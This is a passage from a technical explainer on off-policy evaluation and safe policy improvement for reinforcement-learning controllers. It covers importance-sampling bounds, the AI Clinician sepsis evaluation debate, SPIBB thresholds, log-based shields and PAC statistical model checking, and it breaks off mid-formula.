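Fitted Q evaluation estimates the probability of a crash after each state and action without using importance weights. It starts with a guess $f_0$ and repeatedly fits a new function $f_k$ to the recorded transitions. The target for a transition to $s'$ is 1 if $s'$ is a crash, 0 if it is a safe ending, and otherwise the average of $f_{k-1}(s',a')$ over the controller's actions $a'$. With a separate value for each state-action pair and a starting guess of zero, $k$ rounds give exactly the $k$-step crash probability in the raw-frequency model. In large models, an analyst fits a restricted family of functions instead, and the guarantees then require Bellman completeness and a bounded concentrability coefficient. Without completeness, the method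 can diverge even if the log is infinite and the family contains the true crash probability function.

Marginalized importance sampling keeps the weights but replaces the product of past action ratios with one ratio for the current state. This ratio is the probability that the controller is in that state at step $t$, divided by the same probability for the logging policy. In the one-state system it is about 1, so every use of the first action has a weight of about 2, even at step 20. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) derives an error bound close to the Cramér-Rao bound, the smallest variance that any unbiased estimator can have. However, the analyst has to estimate the state ratios from the log, and they are useful only if the recorded state is complete, so the method loses the main advantage of importance sampling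 over a learned model.

### A bound with stated confidence

A guarantee needs a limit with a stated confidence, and large weights make this difficult. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, derive a lower bound on a controller's average return. To apply it to safety, give each safe run a return of 1 and each crash a return of 0, so that the average return is $1 - x_\pi$. Let $X_i = w(\tau_i)\,(1 - Z(\tau_i))$, fix a threshold $c$ in advance, and let $Y_i$ be the smaller of $X_i$ and $c$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

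$$1 - x_\pi(s_0) \;\ge\; \bar Y - \sqrt{\frac{2\,V \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7\,c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $\bar Y$ is the mean of the $Y_i$ and $V$ their sample variance. Capping the weighted returns can only lower their average, so the lower bound stays valid. A low threshold loses some of the average, while a high one enlarges the last term. Thomas and colleagues use a twentieth of the data to choose the threshold and the rest to compute the bound.

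One test of the bound used 100,000 runs of 20 steps each, in which a simulated car has to climb out of a valley. The average weighted return was 0.191. A single run's weighted return could in theory have reached about 2.5 billion, but the largest observed was about 316.

| Inequality | 95% lower bound on a return between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
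| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Thomas and colleagues | 0.154 |

In a second test, a policy chose between two kinds of advertisement over 20 steps, and a simulator trained on data from a large company's website generated the users' clicks. The new policy averaged 0.086 clicks per user and the old one 0.0765. The test needed 2 million recorded runs to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better. That number is practical for a website with several hundred thousand visitors a day, but few physical machines produce so many runs.

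The bound can be loose even in a one-step task. For the narrow-route controller, with $c = 100$ and 95% confidence, it still allows a crash probability of up to 36%. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit for 100 crash-free trips is only 2.95%. Most of the difference arises because the number of narrow trips in the log is random, which affects the importance-sampling average but not an interval computed from those trips alone.

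Later methods obtained tighter bounds by assuming more. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) found that the bound of Thomas and colleagues was close to zero in its own small-sample tests, and noted that a tight bound could take ten million runs. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) gives a tighter bound that holds if the true value function belongs to a family the analyst chooses.

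### Rare failures

An estimate built from crashes is zero whenever the log contains no crash in a matching run, whether because the controller is safe, few runs match, or the support condition fails. The lower bound above avoids this problem because it counts matching safe runs. If no run matches, the bound falls below zero, and the upper limit on the crash probability is 100%. Thomas and colleagues also prove that the bound stays valid when the support condition fails, since the missing runs can only lower the estimated return.

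The bootstrap is more dangerous for this purpose. It draws many samples from the log, with replacement, and uses the spread of their estimates as a confidence interval. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) combines it with learned models, which takes far less data than importance sampling, but the confidence level is only approximate. Resampling can't produce a type of failure that the log lacks. If no matching run ended in a crash, every importance-sampling estimate of the crash rate is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

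### The AI Clinician

A medical example shows how little of a large log may support an evaluation. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses are uncertain. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a system that learned doses from hospital records. The system sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and treatments into 25 combinations of doses, with one decision every four hours. On a scale from −100 for death to +100 for survival, its policy had a median estimated value of 84.5 in a separate set of 79,073 admissions, compared with 56.9 for the doctors.

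These figures came from weighted importance sampling with bootstrap intervals. If a policy recommends only one treatment at each decision, this method gives zero weight to any patient whose doctors departed from the policy even once. The developers therefore evaluated a softened version that followed the recommendation 99% of the time and otherwise chose among the other 24 treatments. If those 24 share the remaining 1% equally, each disagreement still cuts a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400 compared with agreement on an equally common treatment.

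Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) had described the problem a few months earlier in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. The group included three of the AI Clinician's developers but evaluated a different learned policy. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 had a non-zero weight. Their records covered an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients. If all 25 patients had survived, the 95% upper limit on mortality would still be 11%, and that limit would be valid only if the 25 were representative of the rest.

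In the same tests, a policy of never treating anyone appeared to perform best under one weighted estimator. Only untreated patients counted towards its value, and doctors mostly leave patients untreated when the risk is low. In principle, very large weights on severely ill patients who went untreated would correct for this, but the log contains hardly any such patients. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) gave this as one reason for not using off-policy evaluation in its work on sepsis. A weighted doubly robust estimator didn't solve the problem either, because it carried over the model's overestimates. The model's estimate for the learned policy was higher than even zero mortality would normally justify.

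Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in the AI Clinician's published results, too, giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors did in most of the 500 models its developers had built. They argued that the system could raise its score by acting differently from doctors in hard cases, because those patients would then hardly count towards it. They also rebuilt the system and showed a patient for whom it recommended no treatment during hours of low blood pressure. This part of the critique is weaker, since they used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both kinds of drug.

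The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They agreed that the no-drug estimate reflected only the healthiest patients, but said their policy was different because it gave more vasopressors than doctors did. They also stressed that the system was far from ready for clinical use. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. But this is evidence about single steps, and the records averaged about 14 steps. Even if doctors had chosen the recommended treatment half the time at every step, only about one 14-step history in 16,000 would match the policy throughout.

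The reply also reported that, in a simulation of 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy, the learned model predicted 22.47% mortality, compared with 22.5% in the data. This match is little evidence that the model can predict outcomes under a new policy, because a raw-frequency model almost automatically reproduces the failure rate of the policy that generated its data.

As further evidence, the 2018 paper reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for their own learned policy, but also for random treatment and for no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, which can produce this pattern whether or not the recommendations are good.

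Later research moved towards checks that don't depend on matching histories. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, assessed the AI Clinician against four clinical hazards. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied a different sepsis model. In 6,928 patients, weighted importance sampling gave its policy a significantly higher value than the doctors', but in cases where the reasonable treatments varied widely, the estimate slightly favoured the doctors. The researchers then gave 228 physicians complex cases for which an expert panel had rated every possible treatment. Always following the model's advice would have produced an optimal choice 31.8% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without advice. The ratings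 are expert opinions, not patient outcomes, but they cover treatments that few doctors in the log chose.

### Checking one method against the other

Importance sampling relies on the logging policy's action probabilities, which a model-based bound doesn't use, and it doesn't need the complete state that the bound relies on. If enough runs match the new controller, a disagreement between the two methods can therefore reveal a mistake.

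Suppose a robot drives two stretches of corridor, each either fast or slow. Driving fast on both overheats the brakes and causes a crash on the second stretch in 10% of runs, while every other combination is safe. The log doesn't record brake temperature, and the logging policy drives fast 10% of the time on each stretch, independently. In 10,000 runs, the robot drives fast on the second stretch about 1,000 times and crashes in about ten of them. The learned model therefore predicts a 1% crash probability for an always-fast controller, and the Clopper-Pearson interval puts it below 2%. But all ten crashes occur in the roughly 100 runs that are fast on both stretches. Importance sampling weights each of these runs by 100 and gives the correct crash probability, $10 \times 100/10{,}000 = 10\%$. If the true risk were below 2%, ten crashes in 100 such runs would occur less than once in 10,000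 logs, so the analyst has good reason to look for a missing variable or wrong logging probabilities.

Agreement is weaker evidence, because both approaches use the same log. On the narrow route, the raw-frequency model, importance sampling and fitted Q evaluation all give a crash probability of 0%. Mislabelled crashes affect both approaches, and both describe the environment as it was during recording, so neither would reveal the shelf that later appeared on the wide route. If the people who made the log reacted to something it doesn't record, both can be biased in the same direction. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI tools for sepsis, describes such unrecorded factors as common in medicine, where a doctor's overall impression of a patient may never enter the record.

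## Can a new controller be guaranteed not to do worse than the old one?

A log contains plenty of evidence about the logging policy that produced it, even when it contains little about a new controller. An operator who can't prove that the new controller is safe may still be able to prove that it performs about as well as the old one. Researchers call this problem safe policy improvement.

### A tolerance and a confidence level

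Let $\rho(\pi, M)$ be the expected total of discounted rewards that policy $\pi$ earns in model $M$. Given a log $D$, the logging policy $\pi_D$, a tolerance $\zeta$ and an error probability $\delta$, the task is to compute a policy $\pi$ such that

$$\Pr_D\big(\rho(\pi, M^*) \ge \rho(\pi_D, M^*) - \zeta\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Returning the logging policy always satisfies this condition, so a useful method also has to find improvements when the log supports them. The tolerance means that an "improved" policy may be slightly worse than the logging policy.

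The delivery robot's logging policy, which takes the narrow route in 1% of trips, has a true crash rate of 1.01%. With a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, a new controller may crash in up to 1.11% of trips. The narrow-route controller crashes in 2% of trips, so it fails the condition.

### Comparing both policies in the same model

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, start from a set $\Xi$ of models that very probably contains the true one, much like an interval MDP. They look for the policy with the largest guaranteed gain over the logging policy:

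$$\max_\pi \min_{M \in \Xi} \big[\rho(\pi, M) - \rho(\pi_D, M)\big].$$

The logging policy has a gain of zero, so the maximum can't be negative.

The comparison evaluates both policies under the same model. A simpler test compares the new policy's worst case with the logging policy's best case, but it can reject obvious improvements. In one example, both policies depend on the same uncertain transition. The logging policy earns either −10 or 10, and the new policy always earns 1 more. The simpler test compares −9 with 10 and rejects the new policy. It would also reject the logging policy compared with itself, since −10 is less than 10.

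The better formulation is NP-hard to solve, and so is even the smaller problem of finding the worst model for one given policy. That model has to be both bad for the new policy and good for the old one, so a state-by-state calculation no longer works. The best policy may also have to choose actions at random. Suppose one change to the old policy gains 1 in model A and nothing in model B, and another does the reverse. Neither change guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with a coin toss guarantees an expected gain of one half.

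For the delivery robot, the solution is the logging policy itself. At 95% joint confidence, the crash rate is between 0% and about 4% on the narrow route and between 0.8% and 1.2% on the wide one. These ranges overlap, so any shift towards either route could raise the crash rate. However, always taking the wide route could add at most about 0.01 percentage points, which is within any reasonable tolerance.

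Petrik and colleagues also give a fast approximation, which assumes the model has no error for the actions the logging policy takes. In their tests on a small grid problem, it improved on the old policy more than the alternatives did when data were scarce. But Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, point out that if the logging policy takes each action at least some of the time, the approximation treats the entire raw-frequency model as error-free. The delivery robot would then always take the narrow route.

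### Testing a candidate on held-out data

High-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas and colleagues proposed in 2015, needs no model. The analyst splits the log, uses one part to find a promising policy, and applies importance sampling to the other part to compute a lower confidence bound on that policy's performance. The new policy replaces the old one only if the bound exceeds the required level. An analyst who tests several candidates on the same held-out data has to divide the allowed error probability among them.

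The narrow-route controller would fail this test. Even with the full log, the importance-sampling bound allows it a crash probability of up to 36%.

Choosing a confidence bound is difficult. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) describes bounds based on concentration inequalities as conservative and those based on the bootstrap as too optimistic. A third kind assumes that the estimate is normally distributed, which is false for small logs. The test also accepts or rejects the candidate as a whole, even if it is clearly better in some states and doubtful only in others.

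### Baseline bootstrapping

Laroche and colleagues' method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), decides separately for each state and action. ("Baseline" is their name for the logging policy, and this bootstrapping has nothing to do with the statistical bootstrap.) It works as follows:

1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the log.
2. Choose a threshold $N_\wedge$ and mark every pair with fewer records.
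3. Give each marked action the same probability that the logging policy gives it.
4. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest value in the raw-frequency model.
5. Recompute the values under the resulting policy and repeat step 4 until nothing changes.

Laroche and colleagues illustrate step 4 with a state that has four actions.

| Action | Estimated value | Logging policy | Enough records? | SPIBB | SPIBB variant |
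|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | No | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 40% | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 30% | Yes | 70% | 80% |
| 4 | 4 | 20% | No | 20% | 20% |

Action 4 has the highest estimate but too few records, so SPIBB doesn't choose it more often than the old controller does. The variant in the last column may make a rarely recorded action less likely but never more likely. This variant did better than the original SPIBB in most of the paper's experiments, but the paper's safety proof doesn't cover it.

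For the delivery robot, everything depends on whether the 100 recorded trips on the narrow route reach the threshold.

| Threshold | Narrow route | New controller | True crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Free to optimize | Always narrow | 2% |
| 1,000 | Copied from the logging policy | 1% narrow, 99% wide | 1.01% |

With the lower threshold, SPIBB produces the same dangerous controller as a raw-frequency model. With the higher threshold, it returns the logging policy unchanged, because it can shift probability only between well-recorded actions, and here there is only one.

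Copying helps because the log shows what happens when the logging policy acts. The proof treats each stretch of copied behaviour as a single compound step, whose outcomes the log records directly. The data must therefore come from the policy that SPIBB copies. When Laroche and colleagues used data from a random policy instead, SPIBB still did better than its competitors but wasn't completely safe with thresholds up to 10 and logs of at most 20 runs.

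### Tens of millions of visits

Let $V_{\max}$ be the largest absolute value that a return can have. SPIBB satisfies the improvement condition with

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \big[\rho(\pi,\hat M) - \rho(\pi_D,\hat M)\big].$$

The bracket is the improvement that the learned model $\hat M$ predicts. It is never negative, but nobody knows it before running the algorithm. Setting it to zero and solving for the threshold gives

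$$N_\wedge = \frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}.$$

With 25 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95, 90% confidence and a tolerance of one tenth of $V_{\max}$, the fraction is $32 \times 100 \times 400 = 1.28$ million and the logarithm is 24.9. The threshold is therefore about 31.9 million records per state-action pair. The log would need at least 3.2 billion transitions for all 100 pairs to reach it, which is about a century of operation at one decision per second.

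This requirement may be higher than necessary because the proof is loose. Laroche and colleagues suspect that a factor of 2 in one of their lemmas is unnecessary, and removing it would cut the requirement to about 8 million.

In experiments, researchers tune the threshold. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) uses a threshold of 10 as the best compromise. With that threshold and 25 states, the formula allows a loss of about 179 times $V_{\max}$, although no two returns can differ by more than twice $V_{\max}$. Without a predicted improvement to subtract, the allowed loss falls to twice $V_{\max}$ only when the threshold reaches about 80,000. The evidence for SPIBB at practical thresholds therefore comes from experiments.

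Laroche and colleagues repeated their main experiment 100,000 times on a 25-cell grid. The logging policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Optimizing the raw-frequency model improved the average but fairly often produced catastrophic policies, even from large logs, because some actions appeared only once or twice. A pessimistic method that maximized worst-case performance did even worse. Its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where the log had the most data, and did not head for the goal. The worst 1% of the SPIBB variant's runs still scored above the logging policy on average.

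How much SPIBB helps depends on how good the old policy is. In randomly generated MDPs with a near-optimal old policy, only the SPIBB algorithms were safe in the worst 1% of runs. With a poor old policy, plain optimization was safer and better on average, and SPIBB was too cautious on small logs. A controller that already works well is closer to the near-optimal case.

### Smaller thresholds and shared parameters

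The term $2^{|S|}$ makes the original threshold grow in proportion to the number of states. It comes from an inequality that controls the estimation error for every possible set of next states at once. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, avoid it by breaking each transition into a series of yes-or-no questions: did the run move to the first possible successor and, if not, to the second? Each question has only two answers, so the threshold grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The questions appear only in the proof, and the algorithm stays the same. A further version replaces the general inequality with exact quantiles of the beta distribution. With the same settings as before, the formulas give these thresholds:

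| Bound | 25 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| Original SPIBB | 31.9 million | 100 million |
| Yes-or-no questions | 17.4 million | 20.9 million |
| Beta distribution | 12.5 million | 15.9 million |

Wienhöft and colleagues call even these numbers infeasible in practice. For their experiments, they picked a practical threshold for the original method, calculated the tolerance it implied, and used the smaller thresholds that gave the same tolerance. On the 25-cell grid, the best version began to improve on the logging policy with logs about half as large as the original method needed.

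Knowledge of the environment can reduce the data needed much further. In *Frozen Lake*, where a robot crosses slippery ice, a single slip probability may apply to every move. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) pools the records of all state-action pairs whose transition probabilities follow the same formulas, then compares the pooled count with the threshold. If 96 pairs share one slip probability and each has ten records, each pair counts as having 960.

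Their other technique removes actions before looking at any data. For each state, it calculates the return the controller could secure if every transition led to the worst possible successor. If an action can't achieve that return even when every transition leads to the best possible successor, no optimal policy uses it. Engelen and colleagues also tried a more precise version with a logic solver, but one solver took six hours on a single state-action pair and another had not produced a result after twelve.

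In tests on five environments with 1,024 random seeds each, pooling reduced the data needed by more than a factor of 100 on a grid and in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors. Removing actions reduced it by up to a factor of about 100 in a taxi task and in Pac-Man.

However, an error in a pooled estimate affects every place the estimate is used. In three environments, the worst runs performed worse than the logging policy, and the shortfall was larger with pooling than without it. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 suppressed this effect in rock-paper-scissors. Engelen and colleagues note that every loss stayed within the tolerance the theory allows, but this is a weak test because, at a threshold of 200, even the tightest formula allows a loss of more than 20 times $V_{\max}$ for the 25-cell grid.

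### When nobody knows the logging policy

SPIBB copies the logging policy's action probabilities, but nobody has a list of these for a doctor or a driver. Simão and colleagues estimate them from the frequencies in the log. With $N$ complete runs and rewards of at most $R_{\max}$ in absolute value, they add

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A| + 4\ln(1/\delta')}{2N}}$$

to the tolerance and $2\delta'$ to the error probability. In the example with 25 states, about 64,000 runs would keep the extra tolerance to a tenth of the maximum value and lower the confidence from 90% to 88%. This is a small requirement compared with 31.9 million records per pair. One step of the proof is informal, though: it argues that the dependence between the estimated policy and the log can only help.

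Simão and colleagues report little loss from using an estimate of the logging policy, but Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, found that SPIBB became much worse without the true policy. Their alternative recommends an action in a state only if the log contains at least $N_\wedge$ examples of it there and its estimated value is at least as high as the state's average under the logging policy. States with such an action are called decision points. In all other states, the system defers to the existing decision-maker, such as a doctor.

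If the values in the four-action table are those under the logging policy, their average is 2.6. Action 3 is the only well-recorded action with a higher value, so the system would always recommend it. The system does not need an estimate of how often doctors take actions 1 and 4. For the delivery robot, the system gives the same results as SPIBB. It always recommends the narrow route at a threshold of 50. It defers at a threshold of 1,000 because the wide route's recorded crash rate of 1% is slightly worse than the overall rate of 0.99%.

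Decision points also help when an action leads to many different states. Suppose 1,000 patients receive a treatment and then enter 500 different conditions, two patients in each. A pessimistic model would penalize the treatment because each of those conditions is rare. But the average outcome of the 1,000 patients is still a good estimate of what happens when doctors choose the treatment and then continue as usual. Sharma and colleagues' error bounds therefore depend on the threshold and not on the number of states and actions. Evaluating the combined system still requires either the old decision-maker's cooperation in a silent trial or off-policy evaluation.

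### Not worse is not the same as safe

All these guarantees are relative. If the old controller crashes in 20% of trips, a new one that crashes in 20% satisfies them perfectly.

The analyst can get an absolute guarantee by adding an upper limit on the old controller's risk, which is easy to estimate from its complete runs, to the limit on how much risk the new controller adds. With 99 crashes in 10,000 trips, the robot's logging policy has a 95% upper limit of 1.17%. A new controller that adds at most 0.1 percentage points would have a limit of 1.27%, whose error probability is the sum of the error probabilities of the two limits.

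A tolerance of one tenth of the maximum value is too loose for rare failures. The maximum value of a crash probability is 1, so the tolerance is ten percentage points, which would allow the robot's crash rate to rise from 1% to 11%. The threshold grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, so under the original SPIBB formula, a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points would require about 320 billion records per pair.

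A guarantee about total reward can also hold even when accidents increase. Suppose a crash subtracts 100 points and a faster trip adds 2. A faster controller that doubles the crash rate from 1% to 2% loses one point per trip on average from the extra crashes but gains about two from speed, so it counts as an improvement.

### A shield built from the log

A shield is a filter that removes dangerous actions from a controller's options. Shields normally require a known model of the environment, but Galesloot and colleagues build a shield from the log and combine it with SPIBB.

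They first build an interval MDP and divide its important states into targets, such as the far side of the ice, and unsafe states, such as holes. For each state, they compute the highest probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state first, assuming the worst transition probabilities that the intervals allow. This probability is 1 in a target and 0 in an unsafe state. Elsewhere it satisfies

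$$v(s) = \max_a q(s,a), \qquad q(s,a) = \min_{\mu \in \mathcal P(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\, v(s').$$

The shield permits action $a$ in state $s$ only if $q(s,a) > 1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is the tolerated risk. It then changes the logging policy by dividing the probability of forbidden actions equally among the permitted ones. Finally, SPIBB improves this shielded policy using only permitted actions.

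On the delivery robot's log, Hoeffding's inequality gave an upper limit on the crash rate of 13.6% for the narrow route and 2.4% for the wide one. A shield with $\theta = 5\%$ would forbid the narrow route, so the robot would always take the wide one, whatever threshold SPIBB uses. A shield with $\theta = 20\%$ would permit both, and SPIBB with a threshold of 50 would again choose the narrow route.

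The method requires the analyst to know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. Every state must also have at least one permitted action. If a state has none, Galesloot and colleagues permit the least risky action and any others nearly as good, but their formal guarantee no longer applies. Small logs make such states likely. On their *Frozen Lake* grid, a state-action pair with ten records would have a margin of about 70 percentage points around each estimated probability, which leaves little chance of proving a risk below 20%.

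Galesloot and colleagues compared shielded and unshielded versions of SPIBB and of another improvement method on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | States | SPIBB threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | Reach a goal and avoid five traps | 50 | 3 |
| Wet Chicken | Paddle close to a waterfall without going over | 26 | 7 |
| Frozen Lake | Cross slippery ice and avoid holes | 64 | 3 |
| Pacman | Cross a maze and avoid two ghosts | 118,000 | 3 |

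With small logs, the shielded versions generally did better, on average and in the worst 1% of runs. The difference was largest in Pacman, where the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every log size. With large logs, the two versions usually did equally well. These results support the shield as a practical aid, but they measure safety only indirectly, through rewards. Unsafe states carried negative rewards, so a negative total shows that a policy sometimes entered one, but a policy with a positive total may have entered one too.

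More data sometimes made the shielded logging policy worse. As the intervals narrowed, the shield permitted actions it had previously forbidden, and the original policy started using them again. The improvement guarantee compares the new policy with the shielded logging policy, not the original. If the shield forbids a useful action because the log has too few records of it, the new policy can earn less than the original did.

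The largest gap in the safety guarantee is that the threshold does not account for risk already taken. Suppose a robot passes ten junctions, each with a safe road and a shortcut that causes a crash 15% of the time. With a threshold of $\theta = 20\%$ and plenty of data, the shield permits every shortcut, because taking one and then driving safely carries only a 15% risk from that point on. A controller that takes all ten shortcuts crashes with probability $1 - 0.85^{10}$, or about 80%. Galesloot and colleagues chose this rule to keep the calculation tractable.

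Once the controller is fixed, an analyst can detect the problem by running robust value iteration on the same interval MDP with the controller's choices. For the robot with ten shortcuts, the upper bound on the risk over the whole run would be at least 80% whenever the intervals contain the true probabilities.

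## How should data be collected when more can be gathered?

A team whose log is inconclusive may be able to collect more data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) contrasts the coverage a learner gets from a fixed log with the coverage it must gather by exploring. How much data collection this takes depends on how much control the team has over the robot's starting state and route. Suppose 2% of trips on the delivery robot's narrow route enter a ditch, and the team wants 100 records of what happens there. If it can place the robot in any state, it needs 100 trials. If every run must begin at the start, it needs about 5,000 trips, all on the narrow route. If it has to wait for the old logging policy, which takes the narrow route in 1% of trips, it needs about 500,000.

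Most verification research assumes that each run begins in the system's initial state and that an algorithm chooses the actions, so it can direct runs to wherever it is still unclear whether the property holds.

### Simulating the actions that look best

Statistical model checking means verifying a system by sampling its runs and drawing statistical conclusions. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, gave the first practical algorithm of this kind for MDPs without a time limit. It estimates the highest probability with which any controller can reach a goal, such as "arrived". For each state it maintains a lower value $L(s)$, which starts at 1 in the goal and 0 elsewhere, and an upper value $U(s)$, which starts at 1 everywhere. It then works in rounds:

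1. Simulate a batch of runs. In each state, take an action with the highest upper value. (In the first round, choose at random.)
2. Add the observed transitions to the counts, and compute a lower confidence limit $\underline P(s' \mid s,a)$ for each successor seen so far.
3. Propagate the values backwards through the model, as described below.
4. Correct the upper values of any set of states that a controller can stay in forever.
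5. Stop if $U(s_0) - L(s_0)$ is below the required precision $\varepsilon$. Otherwise begin another round.

Step 3 uses two formulas:

$$L(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \underline P(s' \mid s,a)\, L(s'), \qquad U(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \underline P(s' \mid s,a)\, U(s') + \Big(1 - \sum_{s'} \underline P(s' \mid s,a)\Big).$$

The lower limits add up to less than 1. The formula for $L$ treats the missing probability as certain failure, and the formula for $U$ treats it as certain success. Each state's value is the highest among its actions. In the grey-box case, where the possible successors are known, the formula for $L$ uses the worst successor instead of failure, and the formula for $U$ uses the best successor instead of success.

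Step 1 chooses actions optimistically rather than pessimistically. A poorly recorded action has a high upper value, so it is run more often until the data confirm or lower that value.

Step 4 deals with what verification researchers call end components. Suppose a robot can go back and forth forever between two corridors, and the only way out is a ramp from which it arrives with probability 0.7 and otherwise crashes. Both corridors start with an upper value of 1, and step 3 never lowers either because the robot can always move to the other corridor, whose upper value is also 1. The algorithm therefore replaces both upper values with that of the best exit, here the ramp. In the black-box case, it must first rule out exits it hasn't seen. If every possible transition has probability at least $p_{\min}$, $\ln\alpha/\ln(1-p_{\min})$ visits to a pair are enough for an error probability of $\alpha$.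 With $p_{\min} = 1\%$ and $\alpha = 0.1\%$, that is 688 visits.

The 2019 algorithm replaced one from *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (2014). The earlier method doesn't build a model. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a later version of that paper, explains that the value of one sampled successor can differ from the value of the action, so the method delays each update until it has collected many samples. For a single action with an even chance of success or failure, it needs more than a billion steps before its first update. The 2019 algorithm can lower the upper value to 0.68 after five samples, four of them failures.

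Ashok and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and property for 30 minutes each. The table shows five of them. "Width" is the final gap between the upper and lower values.

| Model | States | Width, grey-box | Width, black-box | Steps before the earlier method's first update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus protocol | 272 | 0.009 | 0.17 | $10^{338}$ |
| Pacman | 498 | 0.0006 | 0.009 | $10^{1{,}801}$ |
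| Zeroconf | 670 | 0.00007 | 0.06 | $10^{5{,}998}$ |
| Rabin | 27,766 | 0 | 0.03 | $10^{110{,}097}$ |
| Firewire | 83,153 | 0.006 | 1 | $10^{129{,}430}$ |

In the grey-box case, 15 of the 16 widths were below 0.01. In the black-box case, only six were below 0.1, and five were still 1, meaning the algorithm had learned nothing useful about those models. So knowing which transitions are possible made a large difference. Guidance also let the algorithm skip much of some models. For the Rabin model, for example, the grey-box version found the exact answer after visiting 7% of the states. The reported widths may be somewhat too small, however, because Kueffner and colleagues later found that the original program didn't divide its error allowance properly.

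*PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (Agarwal, Guha and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to long-run average rewards. It explains that the obvious alternative, learning every transition to the same precision, wastes samples on transitions that hardly affect the result. That method also can't finish until the rarest relevant transition has been learned to that precision, and by then the others are far more precise than necessary.

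### Why repeated checks break the guarantee

An algorithm that alternates between sampling and checking needs a rule for when to stop. If it stops because the data look good, ordinary confidence intervals no longer have their stated confidence.

Suppose a route has a true crash rate of 3%. After every trip, a team computes a 95% Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the crash rate, and it stops as soon as this limit falls below 3%, so the limit is false whenever the team stops. It can stop after 99 trips if none ended in a crash, after 157 with one crash, or after 208 with two. The chance of 99 crash-free trips is 4.9%, which is consistent with 95% confidence. But the later opportunities to stop raise the chance of a false limit to 9.3% by trip 208, and to 100% if the team can continue indefinitely.

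This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm. After $n$ trips, the interval's margin is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. The largest swings of the observed crash rate around the true one shrink more slowly, in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln\ln n/n}$, so a swing eventually exceeds the margin.

Stopping when the interval is narrow can cause the same problem, even if the team doesn't care whether the result is favourable. A Clopper-Pearson interval is narrower when the observed rate is close to zero, so a team that waits for a narrow interval tends to stop when the log has too few crashes. Budde and colleagues calculated that if the analyst checks such an interval after every sample, it contains the true value less often than the stated confidence level implies. Hoeffding's margin is wide and depends only on the number of samples. Kueffner and colleagues couldn't find a case where existing programs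 based on it reliably failed, despite errors in the programs' proofs.

One valid approach is to use part of the error allowance for a rough estimate, calculate how many more samples to collect, and then analyse the data once at that fixed size. Another is to divide the allowance among all the checks, as Ashok and colleagues do by giving the first round half of it, the next a quarter, and so on.

Halving is safe but uses up the allowance too quickly. If each round adds $b$ samples of a pair, the Hoeffding margin after $i$ rounds is

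$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta) + i\ln 2}{2\,b\,i}},$$

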